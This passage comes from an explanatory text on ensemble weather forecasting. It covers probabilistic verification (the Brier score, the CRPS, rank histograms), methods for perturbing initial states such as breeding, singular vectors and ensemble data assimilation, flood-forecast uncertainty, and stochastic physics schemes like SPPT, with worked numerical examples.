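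### Scoring probabilities

Many users care about one event, such as rain above 10 mm. A reliability diagram plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability. If it happened on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and likewise for every other probability, the points lie on the diagonal. The points for a small ensemble miss the diagonal even when its members are a fair sample, because an unlikely event often appears in none of the members and so sometimes happens after a forecast of 0%.

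The Brier score sums up such forecasts in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, use a standard split of the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

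To calculate them, one groups the N forecasts by their probability. Let fₖ be the probability in group k, nₖ the number of forecasts in it, ōₖ the share of them that the event followed, and ō the overall frequency of the event. Then

reliability = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures unreliability, so it should be small. The resolution term measures how well the forecasts separate days when the event is more likely from days when it is less likely, so it should be large. The uncertainty term depends only on the event.

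Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another says 10% on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 are wet. A third recognises the same two groups of days but is overconfident, and says 0% for the first group and 90% for the second.

| Forecast | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
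| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% or 90% | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The first forecaster is perfectly reliable but adds nothing to the rain records, and an ensemble can have the same defect. Leutbecher and Palmer note that a random sample of past weather for the time of year is a perfect ensemble by their definition, since today's weather is one more draw from the same climate. Its rank histogram is flat and its spread matches its error, but its probabilities are the same whether or not a storm is approaching. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, which means a narrow distribution, as long as the probabilities remain reliable. The overconfident third forecaster still scores better than the first, so an unfair ensemble can be more useful than a fair one.

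### The CRPS by hand

The Brier score needs a threshold. The CRPS, which the previous section used to compare ensemble sizes, is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx.

F(x) is the share of members at or below x, y is the outcome, and H is a step function that is 0 below y and 1 from y on.

Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 17 °C and the outcome is 13 °C. Let F be the fraction of members at or below a temperature x, and let the step be 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise. Between 10 and 12 °C, F is 1/3 and the step is 0, so the squared difference is 1/9, which contributes 2/9 over 2 degrees. Between 12 and 13 °C, F is 2/3 and the step is 0, so the squared difference is 4/9, which contributes 4/9 over 1 degree. Between 13 and 17 °C, F is 2/3 and the step is 1, so the squared difference is 1/9, which contributes 4/9 over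 4 degrees. The total is 10/9, or 1.11 °C. For a single forecast, the same calculation gives the absolute error.

An equivalent formula shows the effect of ensemble size more clearly. The CRPS equals the average distance between a member and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, which average 2.67. The distances between different members are 2, 5 and 7. The standard formula averages over all nine ordered pairs, including the three that pair a member with itself at distance zero, which gives 28/9 = 3.11. Half of that is 1.56, so the CRPS is 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11.

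Those zeros penalise small ensembles. In a fair sample the outcome is on average as far from a member as another member is. If that average distance is d, the expected CRPS is

d − ½ × (M − 1)/M × d = (d/2)(1 + 1/M),

which is the rule for ensemble size that Leutbecher used. The fair CRPS leaves out the pairs of a member with itself, so its expected value is d/2 for any number of members. In the example the average over the six remaining pairs is 28/6 = 4.67, and the fair CRPS is 2.67 − 2.33 = 0.33 °C. The drop from 1.11 is large because the ensemble has only three members.

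Correcting scores for ensemble size matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues compare a Met Office ensemble of 18 members with ECMWF ensembles of 50. They mention Ferro's argument for fair scores but do not apply the correction. If both were equally good fair samples, the smaller one would score about 3.5% worse because of its size alone. The fair score estimates how good an ensemble would be with unlimited members, whereas the ordinary score measures the forecast that users receive. In *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, Ben Bouallegue, Ferro and colleagues state that such adjustments estimate the effect of size without bias if the members are exchangeable.

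### Faults that cancel

An ensemble can pass some of these tests without being a fair sample. Thomas Hamill gave the best-known example in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), where the forecasts are too high on some days, too low on others, and too widely spread on the rest. Suppose each kind of day is equally common, the biases are half a standard deviation, and the excess spread is 30%. The outcome should land in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 10% of the time. It lands there on 21.7% of the days with a high bias, 3.7% of those with a low bias, and 4.8% of those with too much spread, which averages 10.1%. The other tenths come out similarly, so the histogram is almost flat even though every forecast distribution is wrong. Separate histograms for the three kinds of day would reveal the faults, but only if the forecaster can tell the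 days apart.

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, found a fault that comparing spread with error also fails to detect. They simulated 100,000 forecasts, each with 50 members whose values varied from day to day with four times the variance of the truth. They chose correlations that made the spread match the error and the rank histogram flat. But whenever the ensemble mean was far from normal, the truth usually lay among the members closest to normal, and the reliability diagram showed that the forecasts gave extreme events much too high a probability.

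They found the same pattern in Canada's operational 20-member ensemble, using its five-day-ahead forecasts of summer temperature less than a kilometre above the southeastern United States. After they removed the average bias, the ensemble's spread matched its error and the histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted unusually warm days too often.

A U-shaped histogram can mislead too. In another of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the members' departures from normal were twice as large as they should have been. The spread was 0.63 and the typical error 1.00, in units of the truth's standard deviation, so the ensemble looked underdispersed. Halving every departure corrected the fault and reduced both the spread and the error to about 0.32. Widening the ensemble with random noise until the spread matched the error gave a flat histogram but made the original fault worse. Dirkson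 and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the members have the right long-term mean, the right long-term variance, and the same correlation with the truth as with each other.

All these tests need many forecasts with known outcomes, which projections of the climate decades ahead do not have.

### Ensembles in use

An early regional ensemble at the University of Washington had five members, so its range should have contained the outcome about 67% of the time. For temperature two metres above the ground, it did so only 29% of the time, according to a talk by the statistician Adrian Raftery (2005). The spread was still informative, with a correlation of up to 64% with the error. Raftery reported similar shortfalls in other ensembles, particularly for quantities near the surface.

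ECMWF's current ensemble does much better higher in the atmosphere. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports a very good match between spread and error for the 500 hPa height in the northern winter. The spread was too small for temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, and more so than in earlier years. In the storm tracks the spread had been too large, and an upgrade in November 2024 reduced the excess by 10%. The spread predicted day-to-day changes in error only moderately well one day ahead but well six days ahead, much as in 2006.

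Forecasts near the ground have also improved. Haiden and colleagues count an ensemble forecast of two-metre temperature as having a large error if its CRPS exceeds 5 °C. The share of forecasts with such errors five days ahead fell from about 7% to 3% in twenty years.

Even so, ensembles remain underdispersed near the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared two 50-member ECMWF ensembles, one physical and one machine-learned, with observations of ten-metre wind from 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. Both were strongly underdispersed, with U-shaped histograms and a slight bias, especially at short lead times. Both also had a worse average CRPS than a forecast made up of the latest 50 observations at each station, which was nearly perfectly calibrated but took no account of the day's weather. After statistical correction, both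 ensembles scored better than that forecast for lead times up to 11 days.

ECMWF seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about the same version of its physical model. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* lists "excessive ensemble spread for surface winds" among the problems that the May 2026 upgrade addresses. According to an ECMWF presentation, the ensemble mean improved slightly after the upgrade, but ensemble scores for ten-metre wind and precipitation became 1–3% worse, partly because the spread was smaller. Findings about the machine-learned ensemble's spread are also mixed. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports too much spread for a range of variables, including 850 hPa temperature between days 2 and 8, while Kocsis and Baran found too little for wind at stations.

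### Errors in the observations

Part of the conflict may come from what forecasters use as the truth. A thermometer or wind gauge has errors of its own and measures conditions at one spot, while a model value represents a grid cell several kilometres across. If this mismatch has variance σₒ² and is independent of the forecast, the average squared error of a fair ensemble against observations is

(1 + 1/M)σ² + σₒ².

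Suppose a fair ensemble of 50 members has a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, and the mismatch has a standard deviation σₒ of 1.0 °C too. The root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean against the station is then 1.42 °C, and about 13% of the readings fall outside the members' range instead of 4%. A forecaster who ignored the mismatch would call this ensemble badly underdispersed. A forecaster who knows σₒ² well can remove the distortion by subtracting it from the mean squared error, or by adding random errors with that variance to the members before ranking the observation. An average bias in the forecast also adds to the squared error, so it can also be mistaken for a lack of spread.

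*Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) finds that the mismatch between station and grid dominates the temperature error at short lead times, and that errors at the scale of the grid dominate later. This fits the results for wind, where underdispersion was worst at the start, but it does not show that the mismatch explains all of the underdispersion.

Forecasters can avoid the mismatch by comparing forecasts with the analysis, which lies on the same kind of grid. Using this comparison, Haiden finds that the spread of ECMWF's five-day forecasts of two-metre temperature is a useful guide to day-to-day errors over large areas. But the analysis also has errors, and it shares some of the model's faults. At short lead times, this can make the forecast error look too small and so hide a lack of spread.

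The right comparison therefore depends on what the user needs to forecast. The ensemble may be close to a fair sample for the average wind over a grid cell, but its members are too close together for the owner of a wind turbine, who needs the wind at one spot.

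## Members that differ in starting state and input data

A fair sample of forecasts requires a fair sample of possible starting states. Forecasters have only one best analysis and a rough idea of how large its errors are, so they need a way to produce plausible alternatives.

### Why random noise decays

The simplest way to vary the starting state is to add an independent random number to every value in the analysis. Tony Hollingsworth of ECMWF ran pairs of forecasts that differed only by this noise. According to Palmer, the differences shrank exponentially instead of growing, because the model's diffusion terms, which smooth out contrasts between neighbouring grid points, removed them.

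For example, suppose that at each step, every value on a line of grid points becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Values that alternate between +1 and −1 all become zero in one step. A wave four points long loses half its height at each step and has 0.1% left after ten steps, while a wave 40 points long still has 94%. Noise that is independent at each point has its variance spread evenly over all the waves the grid can hold, so half of the variance is in waves shorter than four points.

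Most of the variance of the noise also lies in directions in which errors do not grow. In the 1,449-variable model from the second section, noise of equal size in every direction would have only about 7% of its variance in directions in which errors grow. The members would therefore stay too close together unless the noise were much larger than the real errors in the analysis.

### Breeding

NCEP's first operational ensemble used a method called breeding, which lets the forecast model itself select the perturbations that grow. Leutbecher and Palmer describe the procedure:

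1. Add an arbitrary small perturbation to an analysis.
2. Run the model for 6 to 24 hours from both the perturbed and the unperturbed state.
3. Subtract one result from the other.
4. Rescale the difference to the size of a typical analysis error.
5. Add the rescaled difference to the newest analysis and go back to step 2.

After several cycles, the growing parts dominate the perturbation, which is then called a bred vector. In 2002 NCEP ran five independent breeding cycles. It added each bred vector to the analysis and also subtracted it, which gave ten members centred on the analysis. It rescaled the perturbations by different amounts in different regions because the analysis is less certain in some places than others.

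The argument for breeding is that it resembles data assimilation, which is a cycle of short forecasts and corrections. Decaying errors disappear between one analysis and the next, while growing errors partly survive the corrections and grow again. The analysis should therefore contain mostly growing errors, and bred vectors should resemble them. Breeding also needs only the ordinary forecast model.

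### Singular vectors

ECMWF chose perturbations by their future growth instead. For a day or two, a small large-scale perturbation x develops almost linearly and becomes Mx, where M is a matrix that depends on the day's weather. The leading singular vector is the perturbation that grows most over a fixed time, so it maximises

‖Mx‖_f / ‖x‖_i.

The two norms, or measures of size, are defined by

‖x‖_i² = xᵀC₀⁻¹x and ‖y‖_f² = yᵀDy.

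C₀ is the estimated covariance matrix of the analysis errors, so for Gaussian errors two perturbations with the same initial size are equally likely. D sets how much each variable and region counts in the forecast. The solution satisfies

MᵀDMx = σ²C₀⁻¹x

with the largest possible σ, which is the growth factor. The next singular vector maximises the same ratio among perturbations that are orthogonal to the leading one in the initial norm, and so on.

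In a simple system with two variables, x₁ is the error in a broad weather pattern and x₂ is the error in a small pattern that feeds the broad one. Over 48 hours, x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.35x₂. If C₀ and D are both the identity matrix, the size of an error is its ordinary length, √(x₁² + x₂²).

| Starting perturbation (x₁, x₂) | After 48 hours | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.90, 0) | 0.90 |
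| (0, 1) | (3.00, 0.35) | 3.02 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | (3.13, 0.34) | 3.15 |

The last row is the leading singular vector, the starting perturbation that grows the most. Its growth is temporary because, if M stays the same, every perturbation in this system eventually shrinks by 10% every 48 hours. Palmer explains that this temporary growth can happen when the eigenvectors of M, the patterns that keep their shape, are not at right angles to one another, as is the case wherever the background wind has shear. Singular vectors of the real atmosphere also start out smaller than weather systems and grow into them.

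Breeding produces a different perturbation in the same system. If the perturbation starts as (0, 1) and is rescaled every 48 hours, its successive growth factors are 3.02, 1.24, 1.00 and 0.93, and they approach 0.90 as it turns towards (1, 0). The bred vector shows the pattern in which past errors have accumulated, but a new error would grow most if it had the pattern of the singular vector.

Nobody can write out M for a weather model, so ECMWF runs a linearised version of the model forward for 48 hours, then runs its adjoint, which applies the transpose of M, backward over the same period. Repeating this many times gives the leading singular vectors. ECMWF does this on a much coarser grid than the forecast uses, to save computing. It computes 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each target region around tropical cyclones.

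Each member receives a random combination of these vectors, with coefficients drawn from a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations. ECMWF sets the curve's width by trial and error to give the ensemble adequate spread.

### Perturbed observations and ensembles of analyses

The Canadian weather service took another approach in its first operational ensemble, in February 1998. It ran eight separate data assimilation cycles and added different random errors to the observations in each one. The example of the town in the first section shows why this works. The analysis there was 0.2 times the short forecast plus 0.8 times the thermometer reading. If the members' short forecasts vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 °C and each member's reading has its own random error of 0.5 °C, the analyses vary with a standard deviation of

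√(0.2² × 1.0² + 0.8² × 0.5²) = 0.45 °C.

This equals the typical error of the analysis. If all members used the same unperturbed reading, their analyses would vary by only 0.2 °C.

The method works well only if its assumptions about the errors are accurate. Canadian forecasters multiplied the random errors by 1.8 because their system did not represent model error well enough. The members also used different versions of the model and different values for sea surface temperature and the ground's reflectivity and roughness.

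An ensemble Kalman filter goes a step further and takes the weights themselves from the ensemble. For a single temperature, the weight of the observation is

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the members' short forecasts and R is the error variance of the observation. In the example of the town, K = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On a stormy day the forecasts might vary by 2.0 °C. P is then 4 and K rises to 0.94, so the analysis relies more on the thermometer.

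With many variables, the formula becomes

K = P_f Hᵀ(H P_f Hᵀ + R)⁻¹,

where P_f is the covariance matrix of the short forecasts, R is now the covariance matrix of the observation errors, and H converts a model state into the quantities that the instruments measure. If the members that are too warm in the town are usually too warm in the next valley as well, the town's thermometer also corrects the valley.

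A small ensemble produces some of these relationships by chance. Two unrelated places typically show a sample correlation of about 0.14 with 50 members and 0.06 with 256. Forecasters therefore use localisation, which reduces or removes covariances between distant places. Some versions of the filter do not perturb the observations. One of these, the ensemble transform Kalman filter, recombines the members' forecast differences so that they have the covariances the filter requires. Leutbecher and Palmer view it as a refined form of breeding that replaces the simple rescaling with a matrix.

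ECMWF has used an ensemble of data assimilations (EDA) in its forecasts since June 2010. Each member uses the centre's own analysis method to fit a model run to the observations, but perturbs the observations with random errors and adds random terms to the model's physics. The EDA has had 50 perturbed members since 2019. ECMWF also uses the differences among the members to estimate how much weight the main analysis should give its short forecast on a given day.

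### Members from earlier analyses

A time-lagged ensemble combines the latest forecast with older ones for the same day. The forecaster already has these older forecasts, so the ensemble needs no invented perturbations. The Met Office's monthly ensemble of 1985 consisted of seven forecasts from consecutive analyses 12 hours apart, so the oldest started three days before the newest. Palmer recalls that the seven differed too little in skill to matter over a month-long forecast.

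The age of a member's starting state matters much more in forecasts for a few days ahead. If errors double every two days, a forecast started three days earlier already has about 2.8 times the error of a new analysis. Thirty lagged members at 12-hour intervals would reach back more than 14 days, and the oldest would contain almost no information about the day's weather. The members are also not equally likely, so counting them equally gives too much weight to old forecasts.

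### Actual uncertainty or fastest growth

Ensemble designers disagree about what the perturbations should represent. Some perturb the observations or use Kalman filters to sample the full distribution of analysis errors, including errors that will decay. Others use bred or singular vectors, which cover only directions in which errors grow.

Sampling from the full distribution follows from the definition of a fair sample, and most idealised experiments, in which researchers know the errors exactly, also support it. Leutbecher and Palmer report one such experiment with a model of large-scale flow. Sampling the full distribution made the ensemble more consistent with the outcomes, especially early in the forecast, but the advantage was small by about day five. A study with Lorenz's three-variable model concluded that selecting growing directions is unjustified when the full distribution is available.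 In a third study, perturbed observations, bred vectors and singular vectors gave equally good ensemble means.

Nobody has the full probability distribution for the real atmosphere. For example, errors in winds estimated from satellite images are correlated over distances of up to about 800 km, and data assimilation systems in 2007 largely ignored these correlations. This problem also affects ensembles, because members drawn from a wrong distribution are not a fair sample.

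According to ECMWF's documentation, if the 50 random perturbations in a small ensemble happen to miss the unstable directions, the members stay close together and the forecast looks reliable when it is not. In one experiment with a simplified atmosphere, when a small ensemble based on singular vectors had little spread, a large random ensemble reliably had little spread too. Other researchers greatly improved some badly failed forecasts by changing the analysis in directions that lay largely within the space of the leading singular vectors.

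Much of the dispute is about C₀, the assumed errors of the analysis. Suppose the typical analysis error in the two-variable system is 1.0 in the broad pattern and 0.1 in the small one. The typical error of the broad pattern after 48 hours is then √(0.9² × 1.0² + 3² × 0.1²) = 0.95. An ensemble that uses only the singular vector from the table has to start with an amplitude of 0.30 to reach about that spread, so its initial spread is much too small. With the correct C₀, the leading singular vector becomes (0.95, 0.03), which is close to the bred vector.

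Palmer sees this dependence on C₀ as a strength of singular vectors because it lets forecasters use what they know about analysis errors, although critics see it as a weakness. Palmer cites studies in which the simple energy norm that ECMWF uses approximated those errors well. Palmer's main objection to breeding is that it shrinks perturbations of all spatial scales by the same factor. Real observations greatly reduce broad errors but leave errors much smaller than the gaps between instruments almost unchanged.

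### Comparisons of working systems

Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems*, compared the three methods in operation, with singular vectors at ECMWF, perturbed observations at MSC in Canada and breeding at NCEP in the United States. They used daily forecasts of the 500 hPa height between 20°N and 80°N from May to July 2002. Because NCEP ran only ten perturbed members from each starting time, they used ten from every centre. They checked each ensemble against its own centre's analysis.

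ECMWF's ensemble was the best overall, though NCEP's was competitive in the first few days and Canada's towards day ten. Compared with a single run, averaging the members extended the useful range of the forecast by about 12 hours at day six and 24 hours at day nine. In all three systems, the error grew faster than the spread among members, apart from brief exceptions.

The three centres' starting perturbations were very different. ECMWF's were about half as large as Canada's and NCEP's. ECMWF's were largest over the Atlantic, Canada's over the Arctic and NCEP's over the Pacific. Within two days, the maps of spread had become quite similar. ECMWF's spread grew fastest, but at short lead times the outcome fell outside its members' range too often.

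ECMWF also had the best single forecast, so its lead may have come from its model and analysis. Buizza and colleagues therefore measured how well the pattern of differences between members matched the pattern of the forecast error, regardless of the error's size. Over North America and Europe, the best combination of NCEP's perturbations explained about 38–53% of the error variance 12 to 24 hours ahead, compared with 25–40% for the other two systems. Canada's perturbations did best globally. Singular vectors had no advantage by this measure, and Buizza and colleagues suggest that the energy norm may explain their weak performance early in the forecast.

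A controlled test must change only the perturbations and keep the model and analysis the same. Leutbecher (2007), in *Ensemble forecasting and flow-dependent estimates of initial uncertainty*, first did this with a system of 40 variables arranged in a ring, in which errors double in about two days. A Kalman filter supplied the error covariances of each analysis. Ensembles of 100 members started from 180 analyses. Their perturbations followed the covariances of the correct day, the long-term average covariances, those of a randomly chosen day, or no pattern. Using the correct day's covariances improved forecasts up to about five days ahead. Only gross errors in the assumed covariances harmed the forecasts at every lead time.

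Leutbecher also reports a test with ECMWF's model, using 50 members and 20 starting dates in September and October 2006. Perturbations from a ten-member EDA alone gave too little spread at all lead times up to ten days. Combining them with singular vectors looked promising, particularly in the tropics, and ECMWF adopted the combination in 2010.

Palmer shows a later test, from 2017, in which the ensemble was still strongly underdispersed for the 500 hPa height once the singular vectors were removed. This is good evidence that ECMWF's ensemble needs the spread they add, but weaker evidence that real analysis errors lie in their directions. According to ECMWF's documentation, an EDA that accurately represented every source of uncertainty would provide a reliable sample by itself. The singular vectors may therefore make up for errors that the EDA leaves out.

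### How centres build their starting states now

ECMWF still combines the two methods. The EDA runs too late for its newest analyses to be ready when the forecast starts, so ECMWF uses six-hour forecasts from the previous ones. These lack the latest observations. To bring in that information, ECMWF shifts all 50 states towards its main analysis x_c:

x_j = x_EDA,j + F(x_c − x̄_EDA).

Here x_EDA,j is the six-hour forecast of EDA member j, x̄_EDA is the mean of all 50 forecasts, and F is a filter. ECMWF then adds a random combination of singular vectors to each state.

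Cycle 49r1, the model version introduced in November 2024, had no filter, so the shift applied to features of every size. It also refined the EDA's grid from 18 km to 9 km, which exposed a fault that could give a member two centres for one tropical cyclone. This happens if, for example, the cyclone in an EDA member is 150 km from its position in the main analysis. The mean of all the EDA members contains only a broad, shallow low, because their cyclones are in different places. Adding the main analysis to the member and subtracting this mean therefore leaves both cyclone centres.

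*Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2026) found such distortions in about a third of the 50 starting states for Cyclone Freddy on 17 February 2023. Cycle 50r1, in operation since 12 May 2026, applies the shift only to waves longer than about 250 km. With this filter, none of the 50 states for Freddy had a major distortion.

The choice of 250 km is a compromise. A filter that kept only much longer waves lost too much of the newest information and made the forecasts worse, while one that also kept much shorter waves did not remove the distortions. In tests over one summer and one winter, Leutbecher and colleagues found almost no change in the ensemble's probabilistic skill. The fair CRPS for the 500 hPa height improved by less than 0.5%, and only at short lead times. The model was already removing most of the false detail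 during the first day of each forecast, so the filter's main benefit is more realistic starting states.

Canada's weather service now uses an ensemble Kalman filter with 256 members in eight groups, according to NWP SAF, a European body that supports the use of satellite data in weather forecasting. The service shifts the filter's analyses part of the way towards an analysis made with a different method (Caron, Komarov and colleagues). It then runs 20 perturbed forecasts, which also differ in their physics, up to 16 days ahead (Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Ensemble Prediction System*).

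The United States has also replaced breeding with a Kalman filter. Version 12 of its global ensemble takes its perturbations from six-hour forecasts that start from the previous cycle's filter. That version was still running in June 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026). *GEFSv13 updates* (Fu and Barton, 2025) describes a plan to use the filter's newer analyses in version 13. In 2002 only Canada started from an ensemble of data assimilations, but all three centres now do, and ECMWF adds singular vectors.

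### Boundaries, soil and rivers

A forecast also depends on conditions outside the modelled atmosphere. A regional model needs data on the weather entering through the edges of its area, which forecasters usually take from a global ensemble, using a different global member for each regional one. If every regional member had the same weather at its edges, the members would become too similar as that weather spread inwards. The state of the ground also affects the forecast. Version 12 of the US ensemble does not perturb it, but Fu and Barton list soil moisture among the starting perturbations of version 13.

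In flood forecasting, the weather forecast is the input to a river model. Each ensemble member supplies a sequence of rainfall and temperature, and the river model calculates how much of the rain soaks into the ground, how much runs off and when the water reaches each gauge. The forecaster then counts the members in which the river exceeds its flood level.

If all the runs use the same soil state and the same river model, the spread of river flow comes only from the weather. The five rainfall forecasts from the first section (4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 mm) show how much this can leave out. Suppose the soil is equally likely to be dry, with 30% of the rain running off, or wet, with 50%, for an average of 40%. Suppose also that the river model has an independent Gaussian error of 3 mm, and that the river floods when runoff exceeds 15 mm.

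| Uncertainties included | Spread of runoff | Chance of flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4.5 mm | 0% |
| Rain and soil | 5.1 mm | 10% |
| Rain, soil and river model | 5.9 mm | 14% |

Independent errors combine through their variances, so the total spread is smaller than the sum of the separate spreads. The rain accounts for most of it, and the other two sources raise it by less than a third. They still matter for the warning, because no member floods when only the rain varies. The heaviest rain gives 14.4 mm of runoff with average soil and 18 mm with wet soil.

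The relative importance of these sources of uncertainty changes with lead time. In the first hours or days, much of the water that will pass a gauge on a large river is already in the soil or upstream. The main uncertainties are then the soil state and the river model, so an ensemble that varies only the weather will have too narrow a spread. At longer lead times, most of the water has not yet fallen, and rainfall becomes the main uncertainty. This happens much sooner on a small, steep catchment.

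How skilful a flood forecast appears depends on what it is compared with. Large rivers change slowly, so a forecast that tomorrow's flow will equal today's is often accurate, and an ensemble has to be more accurate still to be useful. Forecasters who lack gauges sometimes compare the ensemble with flows that the same river model calculates from observed weather. This test measures error from the weather forecast but misses faults in the river model, because they affect both sets of flows.

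## Members that differ in the physics and numerics of one model

The first ECMWF ensembles varied only the starting state, and their members stayed too close together. Palmer recalls that the spread was somewhat too small by day seven outside the tropics and much too small by day three in the tropics. Larger starting perturbations would not have solved this. If the typical error on day seven was 20% larger than the spread, perturbations 20% larger would have closed the gap on that day but made the spread 20% too large at the start.

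The gap remains even if the starting perturbations are right, because the model adds its own errors. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2017) points out that a ten-day forecast is also a nine-day forecast started from a one-day forecast. An error the model makes on the first day therefore grows just as an error in the analysis does.

### What an averaged formula leaves out

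Let X be the conditions that the model resolves in a grid cell and Y the effect of everything smaller. In the notation of *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026), a deterministic parametrisation is meant to estimate the expected value E[Y | X], while a stochastic one uses random numbers and is meant to represent the whole distribution p(Y | X). In the real atmosphere, Y has only one value at a time, which rarely equals E[Y | X].

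How much Y varies around its average depends on how many clouds are in a grid cell. *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parametrisation* (2024) describes the Plant-Craig scheme, which represents the air rising in convection with a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a cell 90 km across holds 400 similar clouds on average, the number typically varies by 20, or 5%. A cell 9 km across has a hundredth of the area, so it holds 4 clouds on average and the number varies by 2, or 50%. The average therefore becomes a worse guide as the grid gets finer, until the model can resolve the clouds themselves.

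Clouds also join into thunderstorm complexes, which Palmer describes as some 50 km across and able to release energy into the larger-scale winds. Conventional formulas represent a grid cell as containing many separate clouds whose energy dissipates inside it. According to Leutbecher and Palmer, errors that begin near the size of a grid cell can reach the scale of ordinary highs and lows within a few days.

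A model that ignores variation can miss events that depend on a threshold. Suppose convection warms a layer of air by 1.0 °C in six hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and a storm develops only if the warming exceeds 1.5 °C. A formula that gives only the average warming never produces a storm, although one should develop 16% of the time.

Palmer shows the effect in four two-day runs of ECMWF's model from the same starting state, each with different random numbers in the physics. Two potential tropical cyclones lay near Australia and the western Pacific. Only the western one became intense in one run, and only the eastern one in another. Both became intense in the third run, and neither did in the fourth.

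### Different formulas or different constants

Some centres give their members different parametrisations, an approach known as multi-physics. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties* describes how Canada's global ensemble used the Kain-Fritsch convection scheme in some members and the Kuo scheme in the rest. In the tropics at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, the Kuo members were all colder than the others, so the ensemble's temperature forecasts split into two clusters.

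Such clusters inflate the spread without reflecting the day's uncertainty. Suppose one scheme is always 0.5 °C too cold and the other 0.5 °C too warm, and the members using each scheme have a spread of 0.5 °C. The spread of the whole ensemble is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 °C. Once a forecaster subtracts the known biases, it falls to 0.5 °C.

Designers can instead keep one set of formulas and give each member its own constants for the whole forecast. One member might have three times the standard entrainment rate, which determines how much surrounding air a rising cloud draws in. This method can supply far more members than the few available convection schemes, and the German weather service has used it in a regional ensemble. But the members still have different lasting biases, and some may be considerably less skilful than others, so they are not exchangeable.

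Palmer had a more basic objection. He had helped develop a formula for the drag that mountains exert on the wind through atmospheric waves, using the simplest linear theory. He thought it "quite preposterous" that new constants could represent the nonlinear effects missing from that theory. Martin Miller, who led ECMWF's work on physical processes, worried that changing one constant could upset the balance between processes, because condensation, radiation and turbulence have to match deep convection where it occurs.

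Experiments also provide evidence against keeping perturbations constant. When ECMWF ran eight-member ensembles in which the random changes to the physics stayed the same in time and across the map, forecast errors increased. Other researchers used the Lorenz '96 model, in which slow variables interact with fast ones, and replaced the fast variables with a formula. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) recounts that ensembles with random forcing did better than those with altered constants, and that the forcing gave reliable forecasts when it persisted from one moment to the next.

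### Thousands of versions of one climate model

Fixed changes to constants have been most common in climate research, where the best-known experiment is climateprediction.net. Volunteers ran a Met Office climate model with a simplified ocean on their home computers. In 2005, Stainforth and colleagues reported the first results in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*. They varied six constants in the formulas for clouds, rain and convection, using values experts considered plausible. Each run had three 15-year phases, one to calibrate the ocean, one with a steady level of carbon dioxide and one with twice that level.

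Climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles, ranged from below 2 °C to above 11 °C across more than 2,000 runs. Critics object that this range reflects which constants the designers varied and how far. Stainforth and colleagues acknowledged that these choices shaped the distribution.

The range of warming in an ensemble can depend strongly on how many uncertain constants are varied, as a standard feedback formula shows. Suppose the warming is 1.2 °C / (1 − f), where f measures how much clouds, water vapour and other feedbacks amplify it. With f = 0.6, the warming is 3.0 °C. If one uncertain constant moves f by up to 0.1 either way, the range is 2.4 to 4.0 °C. Also varying a second constant that moves f by up to 0.15 either way widens the range to 1.8 to 8.0 °C, although the climate is the same.

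Observations can narrow such a range. Leutbecher and Palmer mention a proposal to test each version of a model on very short weather forecasts, which would give modellers a reason to discard versions with unrealistic physics.

### Multiplying the total effect of the physics

ECMWF decided to perturb the combined result of its parametrisations. Miller and Palmer helped to develop the scheme now known as SPPT (stochastically perturbed parametrisation tendencies), which ECMWF introduced in October 1998. A tendency is a rate of change. In each column of the grid, the scheme replaces the total tendency from the physics, p_D, with

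p = (1 + μr) p_D.

Here r is a random number with mean zero, and μ is a factor between 0 and 1 that weakens the perturbation near the ground and in the stratosphere.

If convection warms a layer by 0.10 °C in one time step while radiation and turbulence together cool it by 0.05 °C, the net change is +0.05 °C. With r = 0.4 and μ = 1, the layer warms by 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07 °C in this member instead. The same factor applies to humidity and wind, so a drying of 0.10 g/kg becomes 0.14 g/kg.

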